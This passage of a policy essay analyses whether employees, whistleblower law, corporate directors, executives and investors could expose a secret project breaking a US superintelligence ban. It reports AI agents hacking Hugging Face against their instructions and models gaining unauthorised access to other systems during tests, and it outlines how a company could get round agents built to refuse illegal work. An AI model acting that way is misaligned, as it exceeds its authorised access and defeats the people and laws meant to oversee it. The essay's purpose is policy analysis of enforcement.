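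Employees of AI companies regularly warn about AI, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had no public tradition of warning about diesel engines. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026. An unofficial copy of its signatory list from that day has 1,134 entries, some anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A few days later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. Swante Scholz, the Google engineer who later endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban, signed the letter.

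The letter is weak evidence that these people would report their employers. Its signatories asked for the ability to slow down later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said they didn't want a pause. Signing also took little courage at some companies, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24 per cent) kept their names off the public list. Some may simply dislike publicity, but an employee who worries about publicly signing the same letter as the boss would probably find it much harder to report the boss for a crime.

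The letter makes it harder to imagine a forbidden project that only true believers know about. Besides Pachocki, its signatories include OpenAI's chief research officer and Anthropic's chief science officer, and a company could hardly run a major research project without such people. But they might still accept a forbidden project. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A researcher who believed a rival was cheating could see a secret project as regrettable but necessary.

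Some AI researchers believe it matters enormously which company builds superintelligence first, and they might feel morally obliged to keep a forbidden project secret. The tax model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that conscience only leads employees to report wrongdoing. Few employees see a moral reason to hide payroll tax evasion.

Money is another reason for silence. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

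Such agreements cast doubt on the tax model's weakest assumption, that employees can't bind themselves never to talk. Kleven and colleagues show that if employees could do this, even a huge firm would evade all its taxes. They assume employees can't, because only organised crime can punish people severely enough for breaking a promise of silence. But a threat to take away $2 million comes close to being severe enough. American courts probably wouldn't enforce a contract that stopped somebody reporting a crime to the government, but an employee might not want to spend years in court to prove it.

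Equity discourages whistleblowing even without a contract. An employee with $20 million in shares would lose most of it if a report led to the "corporate death penalty". A reward would have to make up for that loss, a damaged career and lost friends. The average reward of $46.7 million in Dyck and colleagues' sample might be enough for this employee, but not for a founder with billions. Employees who have already sold their shares have less to lose, and Anthropic's stock market listing will make selling easier.

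### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

A ban would close one gap in whistleblower law by making superintelligence illegal. Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations, and the signatories of the 2024 letter complained that the dangers they feared weren't against the law. After a ban, anyone who reported a superintelligence project would be reporting a crime. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, already protects employees who tell the government about what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. It would protect an engineer who reasonably believed a project broke the ban, even if they misunderstood what the ban meant by "most domains".

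California also has an AI-specific law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and protects some employees who warn about dangers that aren't yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its high threshold, which requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. The final law covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who worked on a secret training run but had no safety duties might have to rely on the general law.

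Congress has not passed an equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect employees who report violations or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in the Senate's health, education and labour committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but their version would also cover contractors. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, also includes whistleblower protections.

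Extending protection to contractors matters because outside evaluators and data-centre technicians may notice things that the company's own researchers have agreed to ignore. But a right to sue after being fired helps only employees who can prove why they were fired. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that objecting is risky.

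The Grassley bill would punish retaliation against whistleblowers but would not pay them a share of any penalty. Some AI employees may be able to get a reward from the SEC instead. When a report of securities fraud leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. A listed company that hid an illegal project from its shareholders might be committing securities fraud as well as breaking the ban. If the SEC collected a $1 billion penalty, the whistleblower could receive between $100 million and $300 million, more than most employees' shares are worth.

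That route depends on the SEC proving that the company misled investors, so Congress would do better to write a reward into the ban itself. Unlike in the tax model, Congress would have to pay the reward from fines or public funds, because the government would destroy an illegal superintelligence and recover no money from it. If Congress offered $500 million, a company with 200 informed employees would need to promise them $100 billion in total to match it. That would ruin most illegal schemes, though a company that expected to gain $500 billion could still afford it. A large reward would also attract false reports, so the regulator would need enough expert staff to sort through them.

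### Automation leaves fewer people to talk

Everything so far assumes that a forbidden project needs a lot of people. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code its staff merged into the company's software. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This suggests that the number of people needed for a given project could fall quickly. It doesn't mean that Anthropic could manage with 26 per cent fewer researchers, because the estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models and people still supervised the work.

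Suppose a three-year project would require 200 people to know about it today, and 20 after heavy automation. The table shows the chance that at least one of them would reveal it. The lowest leak rate is Grimes's highest estimate, and the others are only illustrative.

| Chance that each insider talks in a year | Exposure within three years with 200 insiders | Exposure within three years with 20 insiders |
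|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.025% | 14% | 1.5% |

If exposure would cost a company of Anthropic's size both the project's gain and everything the company was worth, then at the middle rate, a project with 200 insiders would pay only if the company expected a gain of more than about $1.4 trillion. With 20 insiders, a gain of about $110 billion would be enough. Automation could therefore remove most of the protection that employees provide by reducing the number of insiders.

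The remaining people may also know less about what their systems are doing, and they can't report what they haven't noticed. Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to Nolan. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

Automated research leaves more written evidence than a conversation between two scientists. AI agents work by producing text and code, and a company that wants to check their work will usually keep logs. An honest employee with access could copy the logs, and an inspector could demand them. But the logs would help only if somebody outside the project could see them, and a company with something to hide would limit access to prevent that.

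### AI agents that refuse illegal work

If AI agents replace employees, developers could build agents that behave like the more scrupulous employees. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to obey the law even when the person instructing them wants otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever controls them. People who give illegal orders have had to find others willing to carry them out, and a sufficiently obedient AI would remove that obstacle.

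In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic already asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is similar to that of O'Keefe and colleagues. Such schemes have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, so Claude should withhold its own. But Anthropic also tells Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement. That seems sensible while models still make mistakes, since a false accusation could do real harm. The model would therefore be reluctant to take part in a forbidden project but wouldn't report it to outsiders on its own. The constitution may not apply to a special internal model, though, because Anthropic wrote it for the models it offers to the public.

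A refusing agent would also be easier to get around than a refusing employee. The company could describe the work as something legal, divide it into tasks that each look harmless, or retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Copies of one model that see the same instructions will tend to make the same decision, and if they always did, a thousand copies would offer no more protection than one. Using (1 − ε)^N, which assumes that each copy decides independently, would therefore greatly overstate the chance that at least one objects.

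Training an agent to obey can also fail. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke their instructions when they hacked Hugging Face. An agent that ignores its developer's rules during a test might also ignore Congress's rules during a research project.

The proposal would be stronger if the law required AI agents to refuse banned work and outsiders could test whether they do. Congress could make it a crime to train an agent to ignore the ban, and require companies to let evaluators try illegal requests on their internal models as well as their public ones. A company could still hide a model from the evaluators, but it would need people to remove the refusals and conceal the result, and any of them could report it.

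## Directors and executives: does personal liability bite?

A secret project that needed only a few loyal researchers and a lot of software that followed instructions would still need someone senior to approve its budget. That responsibility would fall to the executives and the board of directors, which is supposed to supervise them on behalf of the shareholders. Coffee's deterrence trap limits only penalties on the company, so threatening these individuals might work where threatening the company fails.

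### What a ban would change for a director

Today, directors who approve an attempt to build superintelligence are making a business decision. American judges don't usually hold directors liable for honest business decisions, even disastrous ones. A ban would remove that protection by making the project a crime.

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever their offices are. One of the clearest rulings on directors who break the law is *In re Massey Energy* (2011), posted online by the law firm Potter Anderson. In 2009 federal inspectors issued 10,653 citations and orders against Massey, a coal company, for safety violations, and in April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders accused the directors and the chief executive, Don Blankenship,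 of putting profit ahead of the law.

The judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Delaware allows companies to pursue only lawful business, so directors who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to the company, even if the crime is profitable. Directors therefore couldn't defend a forbidden project by arguing that the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty.

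Directors probably couldn't defend a violation by arguing that superintelligence would benefit humanity, either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status gives its directors more freedom to choose between lawful options, but doesn't permit them to break the law. Strine advised directors who dislike a law to obey it while lobbying against it.

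Strine added that the shareholders would lose if Massey's leaders had honestly tried to obey the law and failed. If an AI company's directors believed their lawyers' advice that a model didn't beat humans in "most domains", they would have a good defence. Directors who approve a secret project therefore face a much bigger threat from the duty of loyalty than directors who rely on a loophole.

### Directors who would rather not know

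Directors could try to protect themselves by never asking what the researchers are doing. Delaware judges have tried to discourage this since the *Caremark* case of 1996. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said a board fails in its duty of oversight if it sets up no system for learning about legal risks, or sets one up and consciously ignores it. Either way, shareholders have to prove that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

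For years, judges dismissed almost all of these claims before trial. Then five survived in the three years from 2019, according to Sidley's *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* (2022). The first was *Marchand v. Barnhill*, about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this wasn't enough for a risk so central to the business, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

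In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar case against Boeing's directors proceed. The judge found that shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety before the first 737 Max crash and ignored warning signs between that crash and the second, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, another Delaware judge held that executives also have a duty of oversight.

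A superintelligence ban would be as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to the ice-cream maker in *Marchand*, so its directors couldn't safely ignore it. But they might not have to do much. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) thought the facts of *Marchand* were too extreme to apply to most mature companies. A board is safe from liability if it sets up a reasonable reporting system and monitors it in good faith, according to *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022).

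A bigger difficulty is that the board would get most of its technical facts from the people it is supposed to supervise. Few directors could tell from a training log what a model was for, and Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on what executives tell them. In a more recent Delaware case, the court considered whether the information given to the board pointed to an obvious violation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. So if a chief executive lied convincingly about a forbidden project, the directors would probably escape liability.

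A board can reduce its dependence on executives by hiring technical evaluators who report to it directly. If the evaluators warned the directors about a suspicious training run, the directors could no longer say that they didn't know. A board that doesn't want to know probably wouldn't hire evaluators, so Congress would have to require boards to do so.

### Who pays when directors lose?

Delaware companies can protect their directors in three ways. The first is a clause in the company's charter, under section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporate law, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Massey's charter had one. Such a clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law, so it wouldn't protect directors who knowingly approved a forbidden project.

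The second is indemnification, in which the company reimburses its directors. Oversight suits are usually derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Strine noted that a company may pay directors' legal expenses in these suits but not the damages or settlement, because it would then be paying itself. The company can reimburse a criminal fine only if the director acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was illegal.

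The third is directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which a company can buy even for losses it isn't allowed to reimburse. Boeing's directors settled their case for $237.5 million, and insurers paid. These policies normally exclude deliberate crimes, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court judgment, so directors who settle before then can keep their cover.

As a result, directors rarely pay anything themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies (those who aren't also executives) had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets.

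Massey's directors escaped the derivative claim in another way. A rival, Alpha Natural Resources, bought the company in 2011, and the shareholders who had sued lost the right to continue on Massey's behalf, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. Alpha could have pursued the claim itself. An AI company's directors could similarly hope that a friendly buyer would not pursue claims against them.

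### Boards that founders control

At several of the main developers, a founder has enough votes to replace the directors.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | A trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of directors |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation since October 2025 | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
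| Google | Part of Alphabet, a Delaware company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes |
| Meta | Delaware company as of 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas company | Elon Musk has most of the votes |

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and in 2026 Anthropic still described the trust as a check on how the company develops AI. That should make Anthropic's directors harder to intimidate than Meta's, since Zuckerberg could vote out any director who asked difficult questions.

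A chief executive can also defeat a board without controlling any votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Replacing the board wouldn't remove the legal risk. New directors who learned about a forbidden project would have the same duty to stop it, and the directors who were voted out would have good reason to report it to the authorities before they were accused of taking part.

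A board full of the founder's friends also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue its leaders, but a judge can let shareholders sue instead if at least half the directors couldn't decide impartially. In *Marchand*, one director owed much of his career to the chief executive's family, and the court doubted his independence. Atkins and Lockwood, lawyers at Skadden, discuss this part of the ruling in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.

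Meta's shareholders were able to sue Zuckerberg, despite his voting control, along with other directors for allegedly letting Facebook violate a privacy agreement with the government. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. Even if Zuckerberg had paid all of it himself, it would have been less than a thousandth of his fortune, so a settlement of that size would hardly deter him from building superintelligence.

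Suing Musk over xAI could be harder. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies refuse derivative suits from shareholders who own less than 3 per cent of the shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, that threshold would be $30 billion. But Texas companies can't excuse their directors from liability for knowingly breaking the law either.

### Shareholders need evidence from inside

Before suing, shareholders usually ask to see the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. According to the law firm Weil (2021), the judge in the Boeing case said that if the records contained no evidence in the directors' favour, it was reasonable to infer that none existed. Directors whose minutes never mention the ban would therefore find it hard to claim later that they had watched compliance closely. Weil's lawyers advise boards to document their oversight with such requests in mind (*Weil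 Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

Shareholders who already suspect something can use missing minutes to help prove that a board was negligent, but missing minutes don't reveal a secret project. In 2025 Delaware limited most shareholder requests for company records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which made emails harder to get. Prosecutors can still get emails with a warrant.

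Shareholders mostly bring oversight suits after a public disaster. The suits therefore increase the loss if a violation is discovered, but do little to make discovery more likely. They do so mainly indirectly, because directors worried about being sued ask more questions, and more people would then know about a violation.

### Could executives go to prison?

The 20-year maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply "in some cases" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). An executive who ordered a forbidden project would be as guilty as the engineers who built it. The executive's knowledge would be the hardest thing to prove, and courts usually require proof of knowledge before allowing a long sentence, as the Supreme Court did in the *Staples* rifle case.

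Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with falsely certifying accounts. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud, but the jury acquitted him in 2005.

Executives can't always escape liability by choosing to stay ignorant. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court explained that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. An executive who cancelled a capability test after hearing that the model would probably fail could count as knowing.

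For some offences, prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive knew about the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An executive can still escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

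Park's total fine was $250. Courts have mainly applied the doctrine to minor offences, and it seldom leads to prison. In 2016, though, an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. A court would be very unlikely to imprison someone for 20 years on this basis. Congress could instead add a lesser offence to the ban, with a maximum of perhaps a year in prison, for executives who had the power to stop a forbidden project and didn't. Prosecutors could then charge executives even when they couldn't prove knowledge.

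American prosecutors often settle with a company without charging any individuals. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred prosecution and similar agreements between prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and many of those individuals were not senior.

If a forbidden AI project has a 27 per cent chance of discovery over three years, as in the earlier example, and prosecutors charge the leaders of a third of discovered projects, a leader has a 9 per cent chance of facing charges. Even if every charge led to ten years in prison, the expected sentence would be about 11 months. Prosecutors would probably pursue a superintelligence case harder than an ordinary corporate fraud, so the true risk could be several times higher. Many executives would also refuse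 to take even a 9 per cent chance of ten years in prison for any amount of money.

Several Massey executives faced criminal liability, according to Midpage's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. In 2015, a jury convicted Blankenship, the chief executive, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of the more serious charges, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. The sentence was short for a case involving 29 deaths, but other mining executives might still have noticed that a chief executive had gone to prison.

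### Does personal liability change behaviour?

In the simplest economic model, it makes no difference whether the government fines a company or its manager. If a manager has a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine for evading the company's taxes, the shareholders can pay the manager an extra $1 million to cover the risk. Their expected cost is then the same as if the government had fined the company.

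Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod showed in *Corporate Tax Evasion with Agency Costs* (2005) why this can fail. In their model, the manager knows how much of the company's tax saving is legal but the shareholders don't, so they can't write a contract that rewards exactly the right amount of evasion. As a result, a penalty on the manager reduces evasion more than a penalty on the shareholders. They did not test this mathematical result on real companies.

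Their assumption fits AI fairly well, because most shareholders couldn't tell whether a better model came from permitted or forbidden research. It fits founders less well, because they are both managers and major shareholders. A founder who owned 10 per cent of a company that stood to gain $500 billion would make $50 billion without any special contract. The company could also pay ten other executives $1 billion each to risk prison, for only 2 per cent of the gain. But it would have to disguise the payments, because listed American companies must publish what they pay their top executives.

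The best real-world test of threatening executives with long prison terms is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally, and wilfully signing a false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under the superintelligence ban. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that managers had increasingly used accounting tricks to improve their reported profits before the Act passed in 2002, and used them much less afterwards.

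But they also manipulated the business itself more, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to reach a profit target. That is harder to detect and usually legal. The study can't separate the effect of certification from the rest of the Act or from the shock of the Enron scandal. Still, AI executives who faced prison might likewise give up plainly illegal projects and comply only on paper.

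Companies whose directors face less personal liability seem to behave worse. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014) that companies incorporated in Nevada, which protects directors more than Delaware does, were 30 to 40 per cent more likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Barzuza and Smith think Nevada's law attracts companies prone to such errors, so the law may not cause the errors.

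Britain has tried to make it easier to hold individuals responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because so many people had shared each decision. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to tell regulators which executive is responsible for what. If something goes wrong in an executive's area, regulators can punish that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first wanted executives to have to prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that idea before the regime began.

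In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators in charge, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell a regulator that its rules work. Penalties have also been rare and small. In 2023 the Authority fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 for his part in a failed 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

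Congress could adapt the British system by requiring every frontier developer to name one executive responsible for obeying the ban. That person would certify every few months, under threat of prison, that they had checked all large training runs and found no forbidden work. Scrushy's acquittal shows that prosecutors can fail to convict an executive even with a signed certification. But the executive would have a strong personal reason to demand access to every project, and a company that wanted to hide one would have to deceive that person or find someone willing to lie.

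## Investors and auditors: would they notice, and would they act?

An executive who had to certify, under threat of prison, that their company was doing no forbidden work would want someone independent to check. Listed companies already answer to investors, who supply their money, and to auditors, who examine the accounts they must publish.

### Three tests for a gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented an offence but neither committed it nor benefited most from it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. His answer comes down to three conditions. These gatekeepers must be able to detect the violation at a reasonable cost. They must be able to block it by withholding something the offender can't easily get elsewhere. And they must be better off blocking it than going along with it, once the legal penalties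 for going along are counted.

A gatekeeper that fails even one condition is useless. A bank that knows about a client's fraud can't stop it if other banks would lend to the client, and an accountant who could stop the fraud may prefer to keep the fee.

### What a listed developer would have to tell investors

Investors could learn about a forbidden project from the company itself, because securities law limits what a company can hide from them. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company commits fraud if it deliberately misleads investors about a fact that matters to them, either by lying or by telling only part of the truth. A company that is hiding another crime can therefore easily commit securities fraud as well. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, secretly fixed prices with its rival Christie's. It broke no accounting rule, but shareholders sued because it hadn't told them that much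 of its revenue depended on the price-fixing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, give this example and report that 35 per cent of the securities frauds in their earlier whistleblower study involved hiding some other violation of the law.

A listed developer that secretly kept working on superintelligence after a ban could confess in its annual report, lie, or write as little as possible. Writing little is the safest choice. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. But an AI company could hardly leave a superintelligence ban out of its annual report, and a vague warning might not protect it. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that its business could suffer if somebody misused its users' data. Shareholders sued, arguing that Facebook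 already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. A developer knowingly breaking the ban would run the same risk if it wrote that it "might" face prosecution.

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, gives an idea of how much a developer will disclose. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also told investors that it had delayed a training run by more than a month to improve its protection against model theft, according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026).

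Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It added that officials might treat it worse than its rivals because of its views on safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the government actions Anthropic mentioned, including export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for checking models before release.

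Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite these warnings, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). People can reasonably buy a risky share at the right price, so the purchases aren't a sign of bad faith. But they suggest that investors would treat a warning about a ban as one more risk to price in, especially if it appeared in the middle of a 69,800-word document.

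Securities law also depends on somebody else discovering the lie. Sotheby's shareholders sued after the Justice Department investigated the company and brought charges. In Becker's terms, disclosure rules increase the loss, L, much more than the chance of detection, p. They increase p a little because finance staff, lawyers and the banks that sell the shares help write the disclosures, and a company with a secret project would have to deceive them or tell them about it.

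### Whom do markets punish?

Investors can punish a company by selling its shares, without suing it. How much they sell seems to depend on whom the company has harmed.

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and the companies lost far more in market value. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the misrepresentation came to light, plus about $3.08 more. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the other $2.71 or so to lost reputation, as customers bought less and suppliers and lenders demanded better terms.

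Investors react differently to pollution. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied companies that broke environmental laws between 1980 and 2000 for *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). These companies' share prices fell too, but only by about as much as the companies could expect to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, with little sign of an extra loss from damaged reputations.

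The usual explanation is that a company's reputation is worth money mainly because of the people who trade with it. Investors who bought shares on the strength of false accounts will want a lower price next time, whereas people who live downstream from a factory may be furious with it but don't buy its chemicals, so their anger has little effect on its sales.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud need not contradict this. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, or roughly €25 billion, but the scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. Investors' expectation of large bills is therefore enough to explain the fall, even though Volkswagen had deceived its customers as well as polluting the air.

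The danger from superintelligence would fall mostly on people who own no shares in AI companies. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to the public. His complaint is fair, but prospectuses exist to inform people buying shares, and those buyers set the share price.

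A company that broke the ban might therefore lose more market value for lying to its investors than for endangering the public. Its business customers might also leave if they stopped trusting it with their data. That could hurt Anthropic badly, since it told investors that it depends on a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue.

Dyck and colleagues, using Karpoff, Lee and Martin's work, estimate that a company loses 25 per cent of its share value on average when a fraud comes to light. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about $438 billion. This loss would add to the penalty only if prosecutors let the company survive, because a "corporate death penalty" would already wipe out its whole value. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a one in four chance of dissolution made the expected penalty about $44 billion. Including a 25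 per cent fall in share value whenever prosecutors let the company survive would raise it to about $77 billion.

Even that assumes the share price would fall. If investors believed that the government would let the company keep a working superintelligence, the news might raise it.

### Would investors want to stop a violation?

Suppose a shareholder discovers that a company worth $1.75 trillion is running a forbidden project, which will bring in $500 billion if nobody else finds out. Discovery would destroy both the company and the gain. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the project is worth $275 billion to shareholders on average, so an owner of 1 per cent of the shares gains an average of $2.75 billion by keeping quiet. At 27 per cent, the chance over three years in the earlier example, shareholders lose about $108 billion on average and should want the project stopped. So investors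 are most likely to tolerate a violation when the regulator is least likely to detect it.

Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. If the project harmed millions of people, their shares would become worthless, but they wouldn't have to pay for the rest of the damage.

Some investors have more reason to oppose cheating. A fund that owns shares in every large developer gains little if one of them cheats and takes its $500 billion from the others. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, can profit from exposing wrongdoing. A $1 billion short position would make $250 million from a 25 per cent fall. But a fund that invests in every developer rarely examines any one of them closely. Short sellers usually work from published accounts, court records and former employees willing to talk, and would have little evidence of a secret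 training run.

Investors' behaviour so far suggests that safety has had little effect on the price they pay. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its valuation more than quadrupled by November. Rapidly growing sales explain the increase better than any dislike of safety promises, but weaker promises evidently didn't prevent it. As a listed company, Anthropic may face more pressure to hurry. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts could treat it as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

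A ban might worry Anthropic's shareholders more than most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If Congress outlawed that work, the company would have to tell investors that it had abandoned its main plan, and some would probably prefer that it find a way around the law.

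### Could investors stop it?

Shareholders can sometimes force a large company to change direction. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded bigger investors to elect three new directors who took climate change more seriously. However, Exxon has since expanded its oil production.

That would be much harder at a developer whose founders control the votes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A trust can choose most of the directors, but the founders hold a special share and, by Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Ordinary shareholders can't easily enforce the trust's rules either. An outside investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant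 votes continuously for a year before it can sue to enforce them, according to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake of that size could cost more than $100 billion. Shareholders can still bring other kinds of lawsuit.

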